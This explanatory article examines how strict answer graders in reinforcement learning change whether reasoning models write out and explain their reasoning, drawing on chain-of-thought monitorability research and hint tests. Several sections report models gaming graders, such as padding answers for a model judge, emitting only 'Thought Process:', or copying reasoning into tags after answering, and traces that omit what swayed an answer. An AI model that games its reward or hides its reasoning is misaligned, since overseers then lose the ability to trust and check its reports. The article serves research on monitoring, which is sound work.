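# How strict answer graders affect whether AI models show their reasoning

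## What does a grader see when it trains a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an early open example, and recent ones include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The written reasoning is called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Developers usually use a pair of tags to separate it from the final answer, which is the part of the response meant for the user. Much of the training for these models depends on a grader, a program or another model that reads each response and returns a number called the reward.

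The training method is reinforcement learning. The model receives a question and produces several responses, which differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The grader scores every response. An update rule then adjusts the network's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring responses slightly more probable and those of low-scoring responses slightly less probable, and the cycle repeats with new questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its model, describes training an experimental version called R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 steps, the engineers sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million graded responses. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares each response with the others to the same question. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics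 competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Training makes higher-scoring kinds of response more common, whether or not anyone intended it. This tendency is called selection pressure. For example, if responses that double-check a sum are right more often, double-checking becomes more common, even though nobody in this loop shows the model how to reason. An unwanted habit would also become more common if responses with it scored higher.

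Five million responses are too many for people to mark, which is why much of this training uses mathematics and code. A mathematics problem can come with a stored answer, and a programming problem with a set of tests to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists the advantages of grading by program: the score is the same every time, arrives at once and costs almost nothing. The alternative is a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. It can judge whether a reply was helpful, which no simple program can, but it only approximates what people want, and the model being trained tends to learn responses that score well where the approximation is wrong.

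### One question, from prompt to reward

Suppose a cinema shows three films of 55 minutes each, with a 10-minute break between films, and a model has to work out how many minutes the programme lasts. It must put the result in a box at the end.

In the trace, the model might first add three 55-minute films, or 165 minutes, to three 10-minute breaks and get 195. It might then correct the total to 165 plus 20, or 185, because three films have only two breaks between them. The final answer comes after the closing tag. It could be a sentence noting that there are two breaks, not three, followed by the box containing 185, or it could be the box alone.

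A simple grader finds the box, extracts the 185, compares it with the stored 185 and returns a reward of 1. Both versions of the final answer get the same reward, and so would a response whose trace reached 195 and then subtracted ten minutes for no reason. This is an outcome-only reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the steps that led to it.

Many graders also check the form of the response. DeepSeek added a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for putting the working between the right tags, but it did not constrain the reasoning inside them. A strict grader gives no reward to a response that departs from the required format, even if its answer is right. Programs that compare answers can also be strict by accident. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of such programs in mathematics, reports that they have trouble matching equal answers in different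 units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A model that answered the cinema question with "3 hours 5 minutes" might get no reward, though any person would accept the answer.

Users often don't see the raw trace, because developers withhold it or show only a summary. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept that developers can have legitimate reasons for this, including that competitors could train their own models on the traces and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information. A user who sees only a boxed 185 cannot tell whether it was a lucky guess. The sentence about two breaks would let the user check the result in a few seconds, but the grader skips that sentence.

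### Three places where reasoning can occur

The cinema question involves two kinds of written reasoning, the trace and the explanation, which is the reasoning shown in the final answer. A third kind leaves no text. Each time the network produces a token, it passes numbers called activations through many layers, and some of the reasoning happens there. For example, a capable model can multiply 3 by 55 without writing anything down.

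| Where | In the cinema question | Does an outcome-only grader read it? | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The false start at 195 and its correction | No | Sometimes, often as a summary |
| Explanation in the final answer | "Two breaks, not three" | No | Yes |
| Result in the final answer | 185 in a box | Yes | Yes |
| Unwritten computation | 3 × 55, worked out in the activations | No | No |

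A Transformer, the standard design for language models, can do only a limited amount of computation without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information moves only forward through the layers while the model produces one token. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this *necessity* to think out loud from a *propensity* to do so, which is the habit of writing out steps that the network could have done silently. The cinema question is a case of propensity for any strong model, and training could remove a habit more easily than a need. Even necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears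 in the text, and a person may not be able to understand the part that does.

Training changes the trace even though the grader ignores it, because the update makes every token of a successful response more probable, including those in the trace. In practice this favours traces that tend to end in right answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes training as in effect a search for the traces most useful for reaching a rewarded answer. The explanation is also reinforced when the answer is right, but it contributes less to that result, because the trace has usually settled the answer before the model writes the explanation.

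### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers judge written reasoning by several standards, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check a piece of reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model score the legibility of traces from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the question, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. The detour through 195 would not lower this score, because a reader can still follow a mistake. Missing steps count under a separate score, called coverage.

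Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. It is the hardest of the three to establish because, as Emmons and colleagues note, nobody can yet interpret a network's internal computation well enough to compare the written reasoning with it directly.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a property of the model's behaviour from what the model writes or does. The property might be whether the model cheated on a coding task, used a particular theorem, or was swayed by a hint. Monitorability depends on the observer as well as the model, since a more capable observer can infer more from the same text. It also does not require complete faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and never writes that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace omits part of the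 computation, but any observer who knows the two times table can still follow it.

A clear trace can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models difficult medical cases to diagnose, then compared the answers with and without particular facts about the patient. In at least 19% of the correct responses they examined, the patient's sex had influenced the diagnosis, and the traces almost never mentioned it. Sex may be a good clue in medicine, but a doctor could read such a trace, agree with each step about symptoms and laboratory values, and come away with a wrong idea of why the model chose that diagnosis. Bürger and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that answer without a trace, so the models had not simply settled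 on an answer first and justified it afterwards.

### The hint test

The medical experiment is a version of a common procedure called the hint test. Nobody can look inside the network to find the real reason for an answer, so the experimenter supplies one by inserting a cue into the question. The experimenter then checks whether the answer changes and whether a monitor, usually another language model, can tell from the trace that the cue was responsible.

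*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a line at the top of the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, C. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, including a fake answer key in the question's metadata and a reordering of the options so that the target always comes first. Its hints always point to a wrong answer. A model that can solve the problem would rarely choose that answer without the hint, so a switch to it is evidence that the hint influenced the model.

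In an invented example of the scoring, a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times without a hint and picks C, which is wrong, 3 times. With the professor's supposed opinion added as a hint, it picks C 18 times out of 30. The hint has raised the rate of C from 10% to 60%, a total effect of 50 percentage points. About 3 of the 18 would probably have been C anyway, so the hint accounts for about 15.

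The experiment cannot show which 15 of the 18 traces the hint influenced. Bürger and colleagues stress that it supports conclusions about a set of traces but not about any single one, so the scoring uses rates. Suppose the monitor reports the hint's influence in 12 of the 18 traces. Dividing the share it flagged (12/18) by the share the hint accounts for (15/18) gives 0.8, so the monitor gets credit for catching 80% of the influenced cases.

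A monitor could catch all of them by flagging everything, so the score must also reflect how often it clears the innocent. The usual measure is g-mean², which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, state as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. For a monitor that catches 80% of influenced cases and correctly clears 90% of the others:

g-mean² = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

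Multiplying the two factors is harsher than averaging them. A monitor that flags every trace scores 1 × 0 = 0, where an average would give it 0.5, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. A score of 0.72 is therefore fairly good, though it may look low to a reader used to percentages. In hint tests, the second factor combines two rates for correctly clearing traces, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) sets out, but the principle is the same.

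The second factor is also less reliable. A hint for C may have influenced a response that still answered A, so a monitor that flags this response is not clearly wrong. Bürger and colleagues consider the "not influenced" labels too unreliable in most cases, so they report only the first factor. Even when a hint has no effect on a question, small samples will suggest a positive effect about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the remaining 40% to compute the score. When they applied this method to an earlier OpenAI training run, they found that an apparent late drop in monitorability on a test for deliberate underperformance was just noise.

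A mention of the hint also doesn't prove that the hint affected the answer. A trace may mention the professor at the end, as a final check on an answer already reached. A hint can also affect the answer without being mentioned. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, so that no single sentence is a natural place for an honest mention.

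### Why the unread text matters

A grader that checks only the boxed number gives no reward for an explanation, and one that also denies credit when text is in the wrong place may penalize it. The question is when that penalty occurs in practice, and whether models trained under it write less, write less clearly, or do more of the work without writing it down.

People who check answers, such as a student with a worked solution or an engineer reviewing a proposed fix, are the most obviously affected because they rely on the explanation. People who oversee AI systems rely more on the trace. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers typically use one AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. After a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents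 and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if the monitoring had been running.

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for such monitoring. The trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be in readable language, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the trace must reveal something that the actions alone don't. A badly chosen reward could damage the first three directly, and the other two depend on them.

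These conditions appear to be weakening. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces remained legible. These reports don't establish that graders are the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the growth in unwritten reasoning to better base models (models before any reinforcement learning) and to changes in architecture. Successive releases differ in all these ways at once, so training runs in which researchers change only the reward give better evidence about graders.

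## How can a strict grader make explaining costly?

A strict grader can penal
ise explanation, even without a rule against it, if responses that explain break the required format more often. A right answer that the grader cannot find gets no more reward than a wrong one. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of graders for mathematics, describes such a rejection as a penalty for behaviour that should have been rewarded. Whether the model then explains less depends on how much the explanation improves accuracy and how often it prevents the grader from finding the answer.

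### Accuracy against format

A response parses if the grader can find an answer in it by following its format rules. Suppose a strict grader pays 1 for a correct answer that parses and 0 for anything else. Then:

expected reward = P(response parses) × P(answer is correct, given that it parses)

Take a model with no separate trace, so that any working it writes down is part of the answer that the grader reads. The model sometimes explains and sometimes gives a bare result. Its explained responses are right 80% of the time but parse only 60% of the time, because the model sometimes forgets the box or writes a sentence inside it. Its bare responses are right 55% of the time, since the network has to do all the arithmetic silently, and they parse 98% of the time. (The numbers in this example and the ones that build on it are illustrative, not measurements.)

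explained: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

bare: 0.98 × 0.55 = 0.539

Bare answers are less accurate but get a higher average reward, so training makes them more common. If the model goes from an even mix of bare and explained answers to only bare ones, its average reward rises from 0.51 to 0.54 while its true accuracy falls from 67.5% to 55%. A developer who watched only the reward would think the model had improved.

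Explained responses score as well as bare answers when about 67% of them parse (0.539 / 0.80), and above that rate they score higher. The threshold rises when explaining improves accuracy less. If bare answers were right 78% of the time instead of 55%, about 96% of explained responses would have to parse to match them. A model that can do most of its reasoning without writing it out therefore gains little accuracy from explaining, and even a small formatting problem outweighs that gain.

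Real graders reject many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that rule-based graders recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Most of those rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation. These figures show that the loss can be large enough to matter, but the condition above depends on the difference in loss between explained and bare answers, which the figures don't separate.

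### What happens in one group of responses

GRPO replaces each response's raw reward with an advantage, which measures it against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes a response's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

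Suppose the model answers a question eight times. Four responses include an explanation, and all four are correct, but the grader can't parse two of them. The other four give only an answer, and three of them are correct.

| Responses | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained, correct, parsed | 2 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Explained, correct, not parsed | 2 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Bare, correct | 3 | 1 | +0.77 |
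| Bare, wrong | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |

Five of the eight responses earn a reward, so the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Every explained response was correct, but two of them earn no reward and get the same negative advantage as the one wrong answer. As a result, the advantages add up to −1.03 for the explained responses and +1.03 for the bare ones, so the update discourages explaining.

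The result depends on how many of the explained responses parse. If only one had failed, both totals would have been zero. If all four had parsed, the explained responses would have totalled +1.51 and the bare ones −1.51, and the model would have learned to explain more from the same eight responses.

Adding up the advantages treats explaining as a single habit that four responses share. The update works on individual tokens, so it also reinforces whatever distinguished the two explained responses that parsed from the two that didn't. The result for a single group also depends heavily on luck, but over thousands of groups the luck averages out and the update's direction roughly follows the expected rewards.

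### When the work is already in the trace

A separate, ungraded trace changes the calculation. Because the trace has usually settled the result already, an explanation in the final answer can help the reader but no longer makes the answer more accurate. Extending the example, suppose that a trace brings accuracy to 80% whether or not the final answer explains anything:

| Trace? | Final answer | Correct | Parses | Expected reward |
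|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Explained | 80% | 60% | 0.48 |
| No | Bare | 55% | 98% | 0.539 |
| Yes | Explained | 80% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Yes | Bare | 80% | 98% | 0.784 |

A model now scores best by reasoning in the trace and giving only the result as its answer. Explained answers must parse 98% of the time to score as well as bare ones, up from 67%. Bare answers also parse 98% of the time, so any extra parsing failures from explaining lower the score, with no gain in accuracy to offset them. If writing the explanation occasionally caught a mistake and raised accuracy from 80% to 81%, explained answers would still have to parse about 97% of the time to match bare ones.

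In the same table, leaving out the trace would cut the expected reward of a bare answer from 0.784 to 0.539. The pressure therefore moves reasoning out of the answer and into the trace, where it is still available to anyone who can read the trace but not to users who see only the answer.

The strength of the pressure depends on how much less often explained answers parse than bare ones. If explained answers parse 97% of the time and bare ones 98%, the difference in expected reward is only 0.008, which may take a long time to have a visible effect. If both parse equally well, the grader exerts no pressure either way, and whether the model explains depends on other factors, such as its earlier training, the prompt or a penalty on length.

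The prompt can also move the explanation out of the answer before the reward has any effect. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 puzzle and arithmetic tasks with a prompt that told them not to explain inside the answer tags. That left the trace as the natural place for any explanation.

Yu and colleagues trained one version of a model to reason first and another to answer directly. On the tasks where the trace ended up having little influence on the answer, the direct version did about as well or better. When a trace doesn't improve accuracy, the reward does nothing to keep it useful, and the same is true of an explanation in the answer.

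### Four kinds of grader

The 60% parse rate in the example was an assumption. In practice, the rate depends largely on which part of the response the grader parses. Common graders fall into four broad types, which treat explanation very differently.

| Grader | Penalises | Protects | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the whole answer | Any explanation in the final answer | Nothing | The trace |
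| Extraction from a tag or box | Explanation inside the tag or box | Nothing | Most text outside it |
| Compulsory think-then-answer template | A missing trace or misplaced tags | The presence of a trace | The content of the trace |
| Lenient parser or model judge | Varies with the parser or judge | Sometimes extra text in the answer | Most differences of wording |

**Exact match** penalizes explanation the most. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a guide for developers, shows how to train a model to name the most likely outcome of a medical case. One of its graders returns 1 if the visible answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The answer "gallstone ileus" fails because the reference answer is "gall stone ileus". An answer with an explanation can never match, so its parse rate is zero, and it scores 0 even if explaining makes the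 model more accurate.

The guide's first training run softened this by giving exact match only 15% of the score and a measure of shared words the other 85%. One answer that contained every word of the reference plus the extra word "linear" scored 0.85, with full marks for shared words and none for exact match. Under the same code, a correct answer with an explanation attached would lose 15% of the reward instead of all of it. But the prompt already included an instruction not to add "explanations, or commentary".

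A developer can switch between a strict grader and a lenient one by changing a single word. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service the company is retiring, lists an operation called "eq", which requires the answer to equal the reference, and one called "like", which requires only that the answer contain it. If the reference for the cinema question from the previous section is 185, "Two breaks, not three, so 185" scores 0 under "eq" and 1 under "like". The drawback of "like" is that "185 or 195" would also score 1.

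**Extraction** finds a marker and grades only what is attached to it. In an example from Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* documentation, a response that puts a few words before a correct boxed fraction gets the full reward. Explanation outside the box doesn't lower the reward as long as the box is there.

XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, includes a grader for GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. The grader looks for four hash signs followed by a number, and to save time it searches only the last 300 characters of the response. The model can explain at any length before the answer, but if it writes "#### 185" and then adds more than 292 characters of explanation, roughly 50 words, the grader misses the marker and gives zero reward. The grader also reads a full stop after the number as part of the answer, so "#### 185." doesn't match "185" and by default earns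 nothing. A model that writes full sentences or adds a note at the end is more likely to lose reward in these ways than one that stops at the number, though neither rule is aimed at explanation.

A correct answer usually earns little or no credit if the model includes an explanation inside the answer tags. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards* documents a grader that requires the text inside the tags to match the reference, ignoring capitalization. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.gsm8k* gives partial credit instead. An exact answer inside the tags scores 100 points, a correct answer surrounded by other words inside the tags scores 20, and a wrong answer scores 10. A model that explains inside the tags and is right 80% of the time would average 18 points, the same as a model that gives bare answers and is right only about 9% of the time.

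PyTorch's grader can also penalise the trace by accident. It reads the whole response as XML, a markup language in which "<" and "&" have special meanings. If the model writes "3 < 4" anywhere in its reasoning, the grader can't read the response, and a perfect answer scores 10 points instead of 100. Training with this grader therefore favours avoiding the usual notation for inequalities in the trace, which the grader was never meant to judge. Plain prose between the trace and the answer tags doesn't lower the score, so a model could still explain itself to the user there.

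**A compulsory template** makes the reward depend on including a reasoning trace. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a response must contain a pair of think tags, followed by a pair of answer tags with a boxed result at the end. A response without the think tags gets a format reward of 0. This keeps models writing the trace even on questions where it doesn't improve accuracy. When Sanyal and colleagues also accepted responses without a trace, the models stopped writing one.

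The protection covers only the form. As written, the pattern accepts any text between the think tags, including none. It also accepts an explanation inside the answer tags if it comes before the box. A template can therefore enforce a strict structure without tightly controlling where the model explains itself.

Some graders base only part of the score on the template, so breaking it reduces the reward less. One of NVIDIA's graders gives 90% of the reward for a correct boxed answer and 10% for following the format. A response with a correct boxed answer but no think tags loses a tenth of the reward, while a strict grader would give it nothing.

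**Lenient graders** accept a wider range of answers, but this doesn't always help a model that explains its answer. Oumi, another training toolkit, has a "flexible" setting for GSM8K that needs no marker and takes the last number in the response as the answer. From "185 minutes, because 3 films have only 2 breaks", it extracts 2. Under this grader, the model does better if it explains before answering, or avoids digits in anything it writes after the answer.

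A model judge can even reward extra text. When OpenAI replaced the word-matching grader in its medical example with a language model, scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points, but clinical accuracy did not improve. The trained model had learned to pad its one-phrase answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, which gave the judge more to credit. OpenAI then wrote a stricter rubric, and the answers became more concise.

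Padding of this kind makes an answer longer without showing how the model reached it. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which a judge tended to approve anything that opened like reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:". The survey also reports that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Replacing a strict grader with a judge can remove one reason for a model to leave out its explanation, but it can also reward text that only looks like an explanation.

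### Limits of the argument

The calculations so far hold the parse rates fixed, but training changes those too. A model that loses rewards because its explanations break the format can stop explaining or learn to explain in the right format.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on long sums with decimals, using a grader that wrongly gave 0 to any correct response containing a particular symbol for setting out equations. Both models often used the symbol at first. They stopped using it, then learned the task and ended up about as accurate as they were under a correct grader. In a harsher version, the grader rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the program used to detect the language. In each case the model found a way around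 the rule but learned the task more slowly. The experiment measured accuracy and not how well the models explained their work, so it supports the possibility that models can learn to write answers a strict grader can parse, but it doesn't show that their explanations survive intact.

A rough calculation suggests when a model would take this route. Go back to the model without a trace, and let *p* be the share of its responses that explain and *q* the share of those that parse. Its average reward is:

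*p* × *q* × 0.80 + (1 − *p*) × 0.539

Assume that training can adjust the two habits separately, and that each small step changes the log-odds of a habit, which is how a network's outputs usually translate into probabilities. The gain from a step towards better formatting is then *p* × *q*(1 − *q*) × 0.80, and the gain from a step towards bare answers is *p*(1 − *p*) × (0.539 − 0.80*q*). With half the responses explained:

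| Explained responses that parse | Gain from formatting better | Gain from explaining less |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.096 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 0.064 | 0.095 |
| 0%, and cannot improve | 0 | 0.135 |

At a 60% parse rate, the pull towards better formatting is about six times as strong as the pull towards bare answers, and above 67% the pressure against explaining disappears. At 20%, the pull towards bare answers is stronger, and the model may stop explaining before it learns the format. The last row describes exact match on the whole answer, where a response that includes an explanation can never parse. A real network doesn't adjust formatting and explaining separately, so the ratios are only a guide. Still, they suggest that a format that leaves room for explanation is much less dangerous than one that rules it out, even if the model handles both badly at first.

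The pressure also disappears when every response in a group gets the same reward. Each reward then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. On easy questions, a model that always answers correctly in the right format can keep explaining indefinitely, because a bare answer never earns a higher reward than an explained one.

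A model that always explains its answers gets 0 for every response under exact match, so it never learns that a bare answer would have earned a reward. OpenAI's guide warns developers that if a model never succeeds at a task, training has no signal to improve it.

Very few successes are enough to end this stalemate. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are bare, and that these are right and parse as often as in the earlier example. With 16 responses per question, about 8% of groups would contain at least one success. That is two or three groups per step at 32 questions per step, the scale of DeepSeek's early run. GRPO also gives rare successes a large weight. A single rewarded response among 16 has an advantage of +3.87, compared with +0.77 in the group of eight. Bare responses can therefore spread quickly even if they are rare at the start of training.

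A habit that the model never samples cannot spread. Egashira and colleagues found that starting frequency mattered in related experiments, where the grader wrongly rewarded any response containing a chosen phrase. When the phrase tended to appear in wrong answers, accuracy collapsed if the phrase was common at the start, but if it was rare, it became rarer and did no harm. These results apply only loosely to the strict graders discussed here, which reject right answers rather than accept wrong ones.

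How often a model explains its answers at the start of training depends partly on the prompt. When a developer tells the model to give one phrase and no commentary, as OpenAI did, the grader may have hardly any explained answers to reward or penalise, and the instruction may account for most of the brevity that follows. The change is also hard to undo, because once a model has almost stopped explaining its answers, even a more lenient grader has few explained answers to reinforce. Training won't favour those few unless they score higher than bare answers.

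## What do models learn when the format is part of the reward?

Experiments with format rewards have given opposite results, depending on what the format required. When researchers stopped requiring a reasoning trace, models stopped writing one, so in that case the strict grader kept the reasoning visible. When others penalised every answer outside a box, one model failed to learn and another ended up with shorter reasoning. Most of this work used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and hardly any of it measured how well the models explained their answers.

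### When the trace becomes optional

Sanyal and colleagues, whose strict template appeared in the previous section, also tested a permissive alternative. They trained six models from five families, including Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1, on mathematics, programming and logic problems. They used three training algorithms in case the result depended on the method: a variant of GRPO; DAPO, which builds on GRPO and lets improbable tokens gain probability faster; and REINFORCE++, which in their runs sampled one response per question and so did not compare responses within a group.

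The permissive reward accepted the strict format, but also alternating blocks of thinking and answering, or an answer with no trace. Sanyal and colleagues report that every run converged on answers without a trace, although they had expected the models to think at length about hard problems and skip the trace on easy ones.

The table gives the final accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, under each reward. For the other three tasks, it gives strict training's lead in percentage points.

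| Model | GSM8K (arithmetic), strict | GSM8K, permissive | Strict lead on rStar-Coder (programming) | Strict lead on ReClor (logic) | Strict lead on Planning-Mystery (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 72.4 | 73.1 | +2.3 | +3.8 | +2.4 |
| Yi 6B | 85.1 | 83.8 | +4.6 | +3.3 | +3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 92.4 | 85.5 | −0.4 | +6.3 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86.2 | 82.9 | +4.9 | +5.6 | +4.3 |
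| Ministral 8B | 89.5 | 84.8 | +1.4 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 94.6 | 86.4 | +3.8 | +4.3 | +4.7 |

Strict training gave the better result in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and its average lead was 3.6 points. Sanyal and colleagues describe these numbers inconsistently. They write that strict training gave better results on GSM8K for all models, but Gemma-3 4B did slightly better under the permissive reward. Elsewhere they call the results mixed, which understates a fairly regular difference.

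The permissive reward did check correctness. A right answer earned 3 points, and a wrong or unreadable one lost 5. An accepted format earned another 3 points, and any other format lost 4. If the two parts count equally, a response in an accepted format scores 6 when it is right and −2 when it is wrong, with or without a trace, so:

average reward = 8 × accuracy − 2

At Qwen-2.5's two GSM8K accuracies, the expected reward is 5.39 with a trace and 4.84 without one. By the condition in the previous section, the model should have kept its trace.

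One possible reason it didn't is that training reinforces only what scores well among the responses the model currently produces. A response without a trace has fewer tags to get right, so early in training it probably fits an accepted pattern more often. By the time the model has learned to use the tags correctly, it may be producing few traces to reinforce. Sanyal and colleagues similarly suggest that training follows the format reward first because it gives a steadier signal than the correctness reward.

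The prompt may also have contributed to the collapse. In the strict runs, it told the model to think first and then answer. In the permissive runs, it told the model that it could think if it was "not comfortable answering the question". This wording presents thinking as a fallback for an unsure model, although Sanyal and colleagues consider it neutral. Because the prompt and the reward changed together, the comparison can't show how much of the collapse came from the reward.

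Sanyal and colleagues also give no figures for the share of responses without a reasoning trace, so it is unclear how complete the collapse was. It did not happen in every run. When they varied the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting behaviour, the model learned the short format under a weak penalty but not under a strong one, where its reward stayed lower. In another run, the change came abruptly at around step 600, when the reward jumped and the responses became much shorter.

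An "answer-only" response can still include an explanation. Sanyal and colleagues print three problems with a response from each version of a Qwen model. The permissively trained model works through two of the problems inside the answer tags and gives just a number for the third. (All three of its answers are wrong, and the strictly trained model gets all three right.) At least some of the lost trace had therefore moved into the final answer, where a user would see it. The strict template preserved the trace, but these examples don't show that the permissive one removed explanation.

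### How strong is the preference for simple formats?

Sanyal and colleagues also ran experiments that rewarded three formats of increasing difficulty. The easy format required only a box around the final answer. The medium format required the box to be inside answer tags, and the hard format required a full trace followed by a tagged and boxed answer. The three rewards were equal, and each format also satisfied the easier ones, so a response in the hard format earned all three.

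The models learned the box first, within 200 to 300 steps, then the answer tags, then the full template. Sanyal and colleagues write in their introduction that the models never learned the hardest format, but in their results they describe its reward rising last. The second account matters more here because it means the models did start to write traces when a trace added to the reward.

The design also guarantees part of this order, because every response in the hard format counts as a success for the easy one. The hard format's average reward can therefore never exceed the easy format's. The delay between formats is still informative, since a model could in principle have learned all three together.

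In a second version, the hard format earned four times the reward of the easy one and twice that of the medium one. The model still learned to box its answer first, but after 150 to 200 steps, the rewards for the medium and hard formats rose together. These curves suggest that a model will learn to write the trace, after a delay, if the reward for it is large enough. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which describes the collapse as persisting even with a fourfold reward.

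In a third version, a response could satisfy only one of the three formats, and all three earned the same reward. Every run settled on the easy format, and the rewards for the other two never changed. The easy format accepted any text that ended in a box, including a full worked solution, so the result shows that the models stopped using the tags but not whether they also stopped showing their working.

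### What a compulsory template protects

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) found the same shortcuts in *Logic-RL* and tightened their format rules in response. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. Under the first, looser rules, the model sometimes skipped the thinking section, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, or filled the thinking section with phrases such as "thinking process here".

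Xie and colleagues then required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. A correct format earned 1 point, an incorrect one lost 1, and the answer was worth between −2 and 2 points. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89% by the end of training. The loose rules were early drafts, not a controlled comparison, so the results don't show that the stricter format alone caused the growth. Still, the shortcuts Xie and colleagues describe match Sanyal and colleagues' finding that models tend to leave the thinking section empty or unused when the grader allows it.

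Requiring tags may not be enough to make a model write out its reasoning. The format reward in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) also requires at least 100 characters of thinking, to stop the model from writing a perfunctory phrase and going straight to the answer. A hundred characters is about one and a half lines of text, and a program that counts characters can't distinguish reasoning from padding.

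A model can also fill in the required template after it has decided on an answer. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could no longer improve the answer. The researchers added a strict format reward to force the right order, but the behaviour continued. The model sometimes reasoned outside the tags, then copied that reasoning into them after the answer. A reader who checked only the tagged text would see plausible reasoning that played no part in producing the answer.

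This weakens one of the usual arguments for format rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies its think tags by saying they mark off the model's thought process clearly, which makes it easier to interpret and analyse. A template does make the text easier to find, but a format check can't show whether that text had anything to do with the answer.

Some developers get models to follow a format without rewarding it separately. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), for example, describes a grader that extracts the text between the answer tags and gives 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 for anything else. A correct answer outside the tags scores 0, so the model still has to learn where to put it. With a suitable prompt, even a base model often produced the right format from the start, and it quickly learned to use it consistently for its reasoning and answers.

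The model kept its reasoning trace even though that reward gave no credit for one. This is a counterexample to Sanyal and colleagues' broader claim that training discards reasoning whenever the reasoning is optional. The result probably differed because the *Open-Reasoner-Zero* prompt explicitly asked for reasoning and because the reasoning helped the model get more answers right.

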